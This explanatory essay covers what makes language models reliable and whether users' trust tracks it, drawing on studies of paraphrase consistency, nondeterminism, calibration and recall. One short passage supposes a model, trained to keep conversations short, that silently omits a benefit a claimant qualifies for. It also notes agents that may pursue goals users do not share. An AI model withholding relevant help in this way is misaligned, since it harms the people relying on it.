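# What makes a language model reliable enough to depend on, and whether users' trust tracks it

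## Reliability, trust and the criteria proposed for relying on a model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to look up facts, get advice and, increasingly, carry out tasks such as changing a booking or editing a company's code. In each case, they need to know whether the output is good enough to act on without checking it first. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 people around the world by the AI company Anthropic, in which the most common concern was unreliability, meaning false or inaccurate statements and the work of checking for them. Engineers have responded with lists of properties that a model should show before anyone depends on it. Psychologists had already spent decades studying why people trust machines too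 much or too little.

### How a model produces an answer

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office puts claimants' questions to a language model and passes on the answers. One claimant wants to know whether a part-time job will end her housing payment. The model consists of parameters, typically billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model became good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. It contains no file of benefit rules in which to look up the answer, but the office's software may attach more text to the question, such as the current regulations. From the parameters and the text it is given, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability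 of a whole answer as the probability of its first token given the question, times the probability of the second given the question and the first token, and so on.

A language model does not check its answer against the world as it generates text, unless someone builds such a check around it. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) contrasts this with a database, which returns either a stored value or nothing. A language model concentrates probability on one continuation when its training covered the fact and spreads it over many when it did not. Sampling from the spread-out distribution still produces an answer, which looks much like any other. Sampling is also one reason the same question can get different answers on different days. Operators can avoid it by always taking the most likely token, though Rabanser and colleagues point out that rounding differences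 and server load can still change the result.

This process produces fluent wording whether or not the content is right. Patterns of grammar and tone recur in every paragraph of the training text, while a particular fact may occur once or never. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. A plausible statement that is false, or that its source does not support, is usually called a hallucination. The paper shows mathematically that training would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training data were true.

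The gap between wording and content is easy to see in translation, because the output can be compared with a human version. For *ELR-1000* (2025), a dataset of endangered indigenous languages of India, evaluators scored machine translations into English separately for fluency and for how much of the meaning survived. Fluency scores were higher for nearly all models and languages. In one example, a speaker was about to cook a star fruit and fish curry. Google's Gemini model translated this into a fluent English sentence about bamboo shoot and fish, and added a gas stove to the list of utensils. With extra context in the prompt, the model translated the star fruit correctly, but its list still included a chopping board and a cleaver that were not in the human translation.

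Readers are badly placed to notice a model's errors because people tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that they still treat polished prose as if it took effort to produce, although software now produces it easily and without expertise. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may make this worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that these models' more orderly and persuasive answers make their hallucinations more believable.

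Some questions have no determinate answer until somebody adds information. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling for a task, R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y), which is the share of the uncertainty about the right output Y that the input X resolves. No model, however large, can exceed it. The shortfall from 1 has a resolvable part, which more information would remove, and a subjective part, which would remain. If the clerk leaves out the claimant's hours and her partner's income, the shortfall is resolvable, because supplying them raises the ceiling. The right tone for a letter of condolence is partly a matter of taste, whatever information is added. A model can also perform below the ceiling, as when it gets a fully specified sum wrong although the ceiling for that task is 1.

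### Reliability, trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Reliability is how dependably the model gives correct and stable results under the conditions in which the clerk uses it. Classical reliability engineering defines it more strictly, as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition requires an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system and a bounded set of operating conditions. They find that AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers and databases, lack all three. This objection is weaker in the benefits office. The office can log the questions claimants bring, count as a failure any answer that would lead to a wrong decision, and freeze the version of the model and of the regulations. A narrow use can therefore come much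 closer to the classical definition than a general assistant can.

Trustworthiness covers all the properties that would justify trusting a system, whether or not anyone does. Reliability is one of these properties, along with fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, so Rabanser and colleagues avoid the word "trustworthiness" for what they measure. A model that gets every entitlement right but discloses claimants' medical details to strangers is reliable and still untrustworthy.

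Trust, by contrast, is a property of the clerk. Two definitions dominate the literature. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. The paper is about people in organisations, and it restricts the definition to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapts the idea to machines such as autopilots, and defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. On this account, the willingness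 that Mayer and colleagues describe is an intention that follows from trust. For a clerk with an answer on her screen, trust amounts to a belief that the output will be good enough to accept.

Reliance is whether the clerk then accepts, checks or rejects the answer. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because it also depends on factors such as workload, the effort of using the machine and the operator's confidence in her own ability. Trust therefore can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A clerk with forty people in the queue may pass on answers she doubts, and another who trusts the model completely may check every answer because her manager requires it.

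*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes trust, a state of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. In its experiment, 418 members of the British public judged an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. They had difficulty telling apart their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The distinctions are sound, but researchers who ask about each of them in a questionnaire may get the same answer to all three questions.

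Whether users should trust a system more depends on what it can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust leads to misuse, which is relying on automation where it is inappropriate, while distrust leads to disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With language models, misuse is usually called overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs or accepting outputs more often than the model's accuracy justifies. The trust gap measures the difference between how accurate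 a user believes the model is and how accurate it actually is. If the clerk believes the model is right 95 times in 100 and it is right 85 times, the gap is 10 points.

A user's trust can match a model's average accuracy and still be wrong for particular kinds of question. Suppose the model is right on 95% of questions about payment rates and 65% of questions about overlapping claims, and the clerk, who gets equal numbers of both, assumes it is right on 80% of each. Her overall estimate is correct, but she will check payment rates that don't need checking and accept too many wrong answers about overlapping claims. She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that follows the capability of each function separately. They also describe temporal specificity, trust that follows changes over time, which she would need on the day new regulations take effect and the model's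 training data go out of date. Lee and See call the overall match between trust and capability "calibration". Machine-learning researchers use the same word for the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

Mayer and colleagues hold that people judge one another's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See's counterparts for machines are performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Process is of little help to the clerk, who cannot inspect billions of parameters, and purpose supports only a general expectation. She therefore has to base her trust mostly on performance, but she sees only a small and haphazard sample of it, much of which she never gets to verify. Systematic tests can provide the missing evidence, provided that they measure the right things.

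### The lists of criteria

Researchers first gave formal shape to consistency. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, took a measure that Yanai Elazar and colleagues had devised for very short answers and extended it to free text. A tester puts n wordings of one question to the model, compares every pair of answers and averages the results:

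Cons(Y) = 1 / (n(n−1)) × Σ f(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

In the older measure, f is 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Raj and colleagues replaced this with tests of meaning, such as whether one answer entails the other. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with human judgements of consistency, against 0.32 for counting shared words. If the clerk words her question four ways and gets three answers of "yes" and one of "no", three of the six pairs agree and the score is 0.5. A follow-up, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), also lets a tester sort answers into groups by meaning and compute how scattered the groups are.

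The argument for this criterion is that nobody can test every wording claimants will use, so a good result on the tested wording is informative about the others only if the model treats equivalent wordings alike. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explicitly require this consistency for decision-critical work, but accept that variety can be welcome in summaries and creative writing. They also show that an accuracy score can hide inconsistency, because the average barely moves when rewording changes some answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

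A weakness of consistency as a criterion is that a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question. Raj and colleagues found no correlation between consistency and accuracy in the models of their day. Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones could also be consistently wrong.

Zheng and colleagues ask what would make a model reliable as a reference work. They sort answers into correct, wrong and uninformative (such as "I don't know"), and they separate seen knowledge, which the training data contained, from unseen knowledge, which the model could neither have read nor inferred. On seen knowledge, a model should give many correct answers and few wrong ones, so they subtract the wrong rate from the correct rate. A model with 60% correct, 10% wrong and 30% uninformative answers scores 0.50, while one with 65% correct and 35% wrong scores 0.30 despite its higher accuracy.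 On unseen knowledge, the only good answer is an uninformative one. They tested this with questions about invented people and about events that had not happened yet, such as who leads a given country in 2040.

Unlike Raj and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues want a model to be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. A wrong answer that changes when the question is repeated gives a clerk some warning, but only if the clerk asks twice. The score that Zheng and colleagues propose for unseen knowledge is 1 − (1 − U) × C, where U is the uninformative rate and C is the consistency of wrong answers. A model that declines 60% of such questions and is half consistent on the rest scores 0.80, yet a clerk who asks each question once still receives a wrong answer 40% of the time. Declining to answer is better than giving inconsistent wrong answers, and a score that credits both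 can hide which of them the model does. The 26 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, all released before mid-April 2024, also did not show the desired pattern very well. Models that were more consistent on right answers tended to be more consistent on wrong answers too, with a correlation of 0.78 when the prompt included four worked examples.

Rabanser and colleagues wrote their list with agents in mind and drew it from industries where failures can kill people. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, car making, process control and several others, and found the same four concerns under different names.

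Consistency means behaving the same way under identical conditions. Certification rules for flight software require deterministic execution, because software that performs well on average can still behave differently on any single run. In an office, consistency would mean that two claimants with the same circumstances get the same decision. Robustness means that performance holds up, or declines gradually, when conditions are abnormal. Aviation engineers test equipment against extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. The equivalents for an agent are a database that times out, a date in an unfamiliar format and a request in unexpected words.

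Predictability means failing in ways that people can anticipate. For a model, this includes signalling when it is likely to be wrong. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways in which a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this with the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket for a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled it out. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot had given no sign of uncertainty and had not referred him to the policy.

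The last concern is safety, in the narrow sense of a limit on how bad a failure can be. Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and tolerate minor faults far more often. Similarly, a model that misspells street names is safer than one that tells claimants to withdraw valid claims, even if both mishandle one case in ten.

Reliability has to be assessed separately from capability because, as Rabanser and colleagues rightly argue, a capable model is guaranteed to be reliable only if it is never wrong. Suppose two models each answer 90% of benefit questions correctly. If one always fails on questions about self-employed claimants, the office can send those to a human specialist, but it can't do the same with a model that fails on a different tenth every week, because it doesn't know in advance which questions to send.

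These lists vary in whether they include the criteria people ask about most often, such as paraphrase robustness (giving the same answer when a question is reworded), recall (the share of relevant facts that the model produces) and the hallucination rate.

| Criterion | Semantic consistency | Model as knowledge base | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase robustness | The central requirement | Related test: the same question recast as multiple-choice items | Part of robustness |
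| Same result when an identical task is repeated | Not a separate test | Not a separate test | Part of consistency |
| Recall | Absent | Correct rate on seen knowledge | Absent, treated as capability |
| Hallucination rate | Absent | Wrong rate, per question asked | No separate measure |
| Signal of likely error | Absent | Uninformative rate on unseen knowledge | Predictability |
| Severity of failure | Absent | Absent | Safety |

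The criteria also overlap. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases where a model answers a question correctly but fails on a paraphrase of it. Such a failure lowers the model's paraphrase robustness and, if the second answer is a plausible falsehood, also raises its hallucination rate. The correct first answer suggests that the model's parameters encode the fact, so the remedy may differ from the one for a fact that training never covered.

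The gaps in the table matter more. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made their measures independent of raw accuracy, so a useless model can do well on some of them. A model that failed every task, and each time estimated its chance of success at zero, would be perfectly consistent and perfectly calibrated. Their list therefore needs a measure of correct answers beside it, which the knowledge-base criteria provide. Those criteria, in turn, do not cover severity, because they concern a model that only answers questions.

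### Necessary for what, and why not sufficient

The criteria are necessary for some uses but not for others. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues also tie the standard to autonomy: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a helpful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable where its output takes effect directly. The clerk who checks answers against the regulations can use a model that would be unacceptable if the office let it send out decisions by itself. The criteria are necessary for relying on a model without checking its work, and they matter less as the checking gets better.

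These criteria are not sufficient even there. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that organisations may treat a good score as permission to deploy. Their more basic concern is that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. Mayer and colleagues had made the same argument about people. Employees don't take bad news to a boss who always punishes whoever brings it, because they can predict his reaction. Similarly, a person who always acts selfishly is consistent but does not thereby have integrity.

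The benefits office could run into this without anyone acting maliciously. Suppose the supplier trained the model to keep conversations short. It might answer each question correctly, however the question was worded, and with appropriate confidence, but never mention a second benefit for which the claimant qualifies. Tests made up of single factual questions would not reveal the omission. Testers would first have to work out what the model should do for the claimant, which none of the three lists specifies.

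## Robustness to paraphrase and repetition

One claimant asks the benefits office whether she will lose her housing payment if she takes a part-time job. Another, in identical circumstances, asks whether part-time work stops the housing benefit. They should get the same answer. Faghih and colleagues write this requirement as f(x) = f(T(x)), where x is a question, f(x) is the model's answer and T is any rewording that keeps the meaning. The formula also covers repetition, where T changes nothing.

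Sensitivity to phrasing is a problem for fairness as well as reliability. Faghih and colleagues point out that people phrase things differently because of their language proficiency, cultural background or dialect. A claimant writing in her second language could get a worse answer for reasons unrelated to her claim.

Robustness to paraphrase is hard to test because small changes in wording often change the meaning. If a paraphrase replaces "stop" with "reduce", a different answer may be correct, and a careless tester would blame the model for a fault in the paraphrase.

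### Building a fair test

Faghih and colleagues took questions from four public benchmarks: SimpleQA (short, obscure facts), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, reword each question several times. For some rewordings it was told to change the structure, such as by reordering clauses or using a safe synonym, and for others to use a particular tone, such as formal or casual.

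The paraphrases then went through three filters. The first discarded a paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter question. The second used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the two questions were interchangeable. The third used a separate model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, and required each question to imply the other. Both directions were needed because a rewording that adds a condition may still imply the original without being implied by it.

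Five human annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic pipeline on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA and 96.9% from SimpleQA, but only 92.4% from GSM8K. GSM8K's word problems contain many quantities and conditions, so a paraphrase can more easily leave one out.

For every wording, the tested models chose the most likely token at each step, so that random sampling would not cause differences between answers. For the factual questions, four language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed. For the math questions, software compared the final values and treated 0.25 and 1/4 as equal.

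### Strict, average and any accuracy

Suppose the benefits office runs a test like this on 100 questions in five wordings each. The model gets 70 questions right in every wording, 20 right in three of the five, and 10 wrong in all five. Its strict accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in every wording, is 70%. Its average accuracy is 82%, because each of the 20 unstable questions counts as three-fifths correct. Its any accuracy, the share it gets right in at least one wording, is 90%. Benchmarks normally report only accuracy on the original wording, which here would probably be near 82%.

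Errors can cancel out in that figure. Suppose the model gets 12 of the 20 unstable questions right in the original wording and 12 right in another wording, but only four right in both. Accuracy is 82% each time, yet eight answers changed from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, so 16 claimants in 100 would have received a different verdict if they had used the other wording.

Faghih and colleagues use two further measures to detect such changes. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings. In the example, the model answers all 20 unstable questions correctly under most wordings but gets eight of them wrong under the original wording, so the mismatch rate is 8%. The second measure is the share of questions with conflicting labels, meaning that at least two wordings received different grades,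 which is 20% in the example.

Of these figures, strict accuracy is the closest to what an office would want to promise its claimants, but it depends on how many wordings the tester tries. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others, it will get five out of five right 59% of the time and nine out of nine right 39% of the time. Strict scores from tests with different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable.

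Any accuracy has the opposite bias, since each extra wording gives the model another chance to succeed. Faghih and colleagues treat it as an estimate of what the model has learned but does not always produce, because a lucky guess at a free-form answer is unlikely. That argument is stronger when the answer is the name of an obscure scientist than when the question has only a few plausible answers. Any accuracy doesn't help the clerk, because she doesn't know which of the model's conflicting answers is right.

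### How often rewording changes the result

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, all now old. Four were OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and nine were small models of at most 32 billion parameters from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The table shows the range across all 13, with GPT-4.1 as an example of a stronger model.

| Benchmark | Change in average accuracy, in points | Mismatch rate | Questions with conflicting labels | Mismatch rate of GPT-4.1 |
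|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | −2.4 to +0.1 | 1.8% to 21.8% | 4.2% to 47.2% | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA | −3.9 to +2.9 | 9.1% to 23.1% | 21.0% to 47.4% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K | −6.4 to −3.3 | 2.7% to 17.7% | 15.1% to 47.6% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | −7.3 to +3.2 | 4.1% to 23.3% | 6.3% to 31.8% | 4.9% |

Most accuracy changes were between 0 and 5 points, but they are a poor guide to how many individual results changed. The clearest case is a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote across wordings, yet its mismatch rate was 23.1%. The published rates work out to 89 mismatches among 385 questions. In 22 of those mismatches the model lost a right answer, in another 22 it gained one, and in the other 45 it moved between a wrong answer and no answer. So the mismatch rate on factual questions can considerably overstate how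 often rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one.

A model can also have a low mismatch rate because it consistently declines to answer or gets the answer wrong. Another Qwen model had a mismatch rate of 1.8% on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 97% of the questions regardless of wording. GPT-4.1-mini had half the mismatch rate of GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark (6.9% against 13.9%), mostly because it was wrong about 80% of the time in any wording. Two different wrong answers receive the same grade, so they count as agreement.

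A more useful figure for the clerk is how often the model loses a right answer when the question is reworded. Among questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in the original wording, the majority verdict across wordings was not "correct" for 11.3% on SimpleQA, 5.8% on TruthfulQA, 4.4% on MATH-500 and 1.9% on GSM8K. Its SimpleQA accuracy was 38.3% on the original wording, 25.0% by the "strict" measure and 49.2% by the "any" measure.

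Some of the instability in mathematics comes from the paraphrases themselves. On GSM8K, every model, strong or weak, lost between 3 and 6.5 points of average accuracy, roughly as expected if a few paraphrases had left out a number. Faghih and colleagues repeated the test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also judged equivalent. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7%. The weaker model really was inconsistent, but faulty paraphrases seem to have caused a third to a half of the stronger models' small mismatch rate. Faghih and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on inconsistency, since real users vary their wording more than a filtered set does, but for strong models on school mathematics the results may well be too high.

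Benchmark contamination, where a model saw the test questions during training, is another possible explanation, but it can't be the whole one. A model that had only memorised the original wording would lose right answers under paraphrase without gaining any, whereas these models regularly gained some too.

Larger Qwen models were generally more stable. Having the models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering lowered the mismatch rate at all six sizes on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. On SimpleQA, it raised the rate at four of the six sizes, including the largest, where the rate went from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning can lead different wordings of a sum to the same result, but it probably helps less with recalling an obscure date, because the model may simply not know it.

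### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

Earlier studies reported much larger swings in accuracy, but *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many tests grade multiple-choice questions by counting the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without reading any written answer. Scored this way on a set of science questions, Google's small Gemma-2 model got from 25% to 90% right across 12 versions of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model instead read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether each matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

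This is a convincing explanation of the large swings in average scores, but a less convincing defence of the models. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 versions of the instructions. The grade stayed the same across all versions for 73% of the questions and changed at least once for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it changed for 48%. This is the same pattern that Faghih and colleagues found, in which the average stays steady while individual answers change, and here it appeared even though only the instructions varied and the questions stayed the same. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take the 73% as evidence that wording has minimal impact on correctness.

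A model's score on a multiple-choice test can depend on the order of the options. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) changed that order on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with up to ten options each. With one order, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 70.5% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 69.5%. With another, they scored 75% and 63%. Depending on the order, a buyer could conclude that the two models were practically equal or that the larger one was far better.

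### Tests on newer models

The best evidence that newer models cope well with rewording comes from engineering problems. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 150 templates, each a short program that generates problems with fresh numbers and solves them. The current version covers eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K3. For the paraphrase test, experts approved 275 reworded problems from 114 of the templates. The models' average scores changed by −3.6 to +2.5 points, and no change was statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested.

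A test can fail to find a difference because it is too small, so Gull and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. They set a margin of 5 points before drawing any conclusions and checked whether the 90% confidence interval for each model's change fell entirely within it. It did for nine of the eleven models, all except Qwen3-235B-2507 and gpt-oss-20b, which had the lowest overall scores on the benchmark.

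These are averages too, so errors could cancel, but few can when accuracy is near 100%. A question's grade can change between two wordings only if the model gets one of them wrong, so the share of questions that change can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. Claude Sonnet 5 got 98.7% of the benchmark right and lost 1.1 points under paraphrase. If its accuracy on the reworded subset was similar, at most about 4% of the problems changed. For gpt-oss-20b, which got 80.8% right, the same calculation gives an upper limit of more than a third. A highly accurate model must therefore be fairly consistent, at least on the kind of question it answers accurately.

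Changing the numbers in a problem caused more trouble than changing the words. Each template produced 15 problems of the same type, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.9% overall but solved all 15 for only 72% of the templates. The problems were different, so this isn't a failure of paraphrase robustness, but it would still matter to an office whose claimants all have different incomes.

Results are less reassuring for recalled facts. *Hallucination-R1* describes a small model that its developers trained to write difficult paraphrases. A paraphrase received no reward if a judge model classified its meaning as changed. Otherwise, it received more reward for differing from other paraphrases and, in a second stage, for causing a question-answering model to answer incorrectly. The developers then tested the paraphrases on other models, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly.

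GPT-5, released in August 2025, was by far the most robust model tested. On the SimpleQuestions benchmark, a single paraphrase made it wrongly answer 9.9% of the questions it had originally got right, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 26.0%. The corresponding figures were 8.3% and 17.6% on PopQA, another set of factual questions, and 6.2% and 14.6% on TruthfulQA. The small Qwen model that had supplied the feedback in training did far worse on SimpleQuestions, at 40.1% and 86.7%.

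This is a stress test, and ordinary claimants do not choose their words to provoke mistakes. The generator also trained against the judge that later certified its paraphrases, so it may have learned to write some that the judge wrongly accepts. Even so, the contrast with the engineering problems is large, and it fits the SimpleQA finding by Faghih and colleagues that a model is most sensitive to wording when its knowledge of the answer is weak. None of these studies counts changed answers to factual questions for a model released in 2026, so it is hard to say how much the newest models have improved.

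### Different answers to identical words

A model can also give different answers to the same question when the wording is identical. The usual cause is random sampling, which operators control with a setting called temperature; setting it to zero turns the randomness off. Nalbandyan and colleagues asked nine models from 2024 the same questions five times at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy barely changed between runs for nearly all of them, but the largest Llama model gave the same answer all five times to only 73.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and the smallest to 37.9%.

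The runs disagreed mostly on hard questions. On the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark, 85% of answers were identical across runs, compared with 29.6% on the hardest. Consistent models were again not always accurate, as Qwen2 7B, the smallest of the nine, gave the most repeatable answers on MMLU-Pro but had low accuracy.

In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) report very high consistency for newer models. They adapted 15 questions about bird flu from Reddit discussions, such as whether the virus can pass from mother to infant through breastfeeding, and asked both models each one 30 times at the default temperature of 1. They also tried five versions of each question that asked for a particular style of reasoning, such as comparing the possible routes of transmission. To compare answers, they converted each into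 a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. The average scores were between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Lists with no direction in common would score 0.5 on this scale, and two long answers about bird flu and breastfeeding are bound to be similar even if one concludes "yes" and the other "no". The study found that GPT-5 was more consistent across the five reasoning styles than across plain repetitions, but the two scores aren't comparable. The repetition score compares single answers, while the score for reasoning styles compares averages of 30 answers each, and averaging removes most of the random variation. The study shows that the answers stayed on much the same subject matter, but it did not assess whether they were correct.

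In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained how rounding and server load can change a model's answer even at a temperature of zero. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round the result of each addition. With three significant digits, for example, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

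A model's answer to the same question can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. The server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, and its software adds up numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The clerk's question might share a batch with a few others early in the morning and with dozens at noon, which changes the probabilities very slightly. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. The model may then pick the other token, and the rest of its answer can change too, as can the actions it takes if it is an agent. A common theory instead blamed graphics chips, which run many calculations in parallel and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines, an AI company, showed that this is not usually the cause. When its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000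 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes the company's main experiment. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the same request 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens. The company then rewrote the relevant software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. With this change, a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

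An office might accept that drawback to reconstruct what a claimant was told or to investigate a complaint. Doing so would not make the answers more accurate, and a reworded question could still get a different one. The finding also matters to anyone who tests paraphrases on a commercial service, as Faghih and colleagues did with the OpenAI models, because some of the differences they count may not come from the rewording. A tester can check this by also repeating the original wording and measuring how much those answers differ.

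### Asking the model to reword the question

A model that answers a question correctly in some wordings but not in others might do better if it considers several wordings before answering. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA. They prompted each model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user meant, and give one answer or say that it didn't know. They report an improvement for six of the seven models, counting only correct answers.

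| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Not attempted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% |
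| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

The main effect on most models was that they stopped declining to answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 3 correct answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. Qwen3 8B gained 1 correct answer and 28 wrong ones. Five of the seven models got worse if we subtract wrong answers from correct ones, as Zheng and colleagues do in their reliability score.

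GPT-4.1 is the only clear success, with 2.4 more correct answers per 100 and almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o also improved on the subtracted score, but because it declined to answer more often, which removed more wrong answers than right ones. The method may therefore suit stronger models, though two old models are weak evidence for this. *Hallucination-R1* reports that fine-tuning models on its difficult paraphrases made them more accurate on reworded questions. That would address the weakness in the model rather than in the prompt.

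The office could instead put each wording to the model separately and take the most common answer. This costs several times as much and adds little accuracy. In the main experiment by Faghih and colleagues, majority voting left GPT-4.1 at 38.4% on SimpleQA, against 38.3% for the original wording alone, and it lowered the scores of most other models slightly. Comparing the answers would be more useful to the clerk, because it would show her which questions get conflicting answers so that she can look those up in the regulations.

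## Recall of learned and supplied facts

Researchers use the word "recall" for three different tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. If a benefits clerk asks for a benefit's savings limit without attaching anything, the model has to produce the figure from its parameters. If she attaches 300 pages of regulations, it has to find the one sentence that states the limit. If she asks for every past case in which the office waived the limit, it has to find all the relevant files in a collection.

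The definition is easiest to see with the collection:

recall = found / (found + missed)

Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant. Suppose an office has 1,000 case files, 40 of which contain a waiver, and the model returns 50 files, 30 of them correctly. It has found 30 of the 40 files with waivers, so its recall is 75%, and 30 of the 50 files it returned are correct, so its precision is 60%. It has also sorted 97% of all the files correctly, but that figure is almost useless because a model that returned nothing would score 96%. When each question has only one fact to find, tests report the share of questions for which the model finds it.

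### Facts learned in training

When a model gets a fact wrong from memory, it may not have stored the fact in its parameters, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it in response to the question. More training data would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark for distinguishing these cases. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training data.

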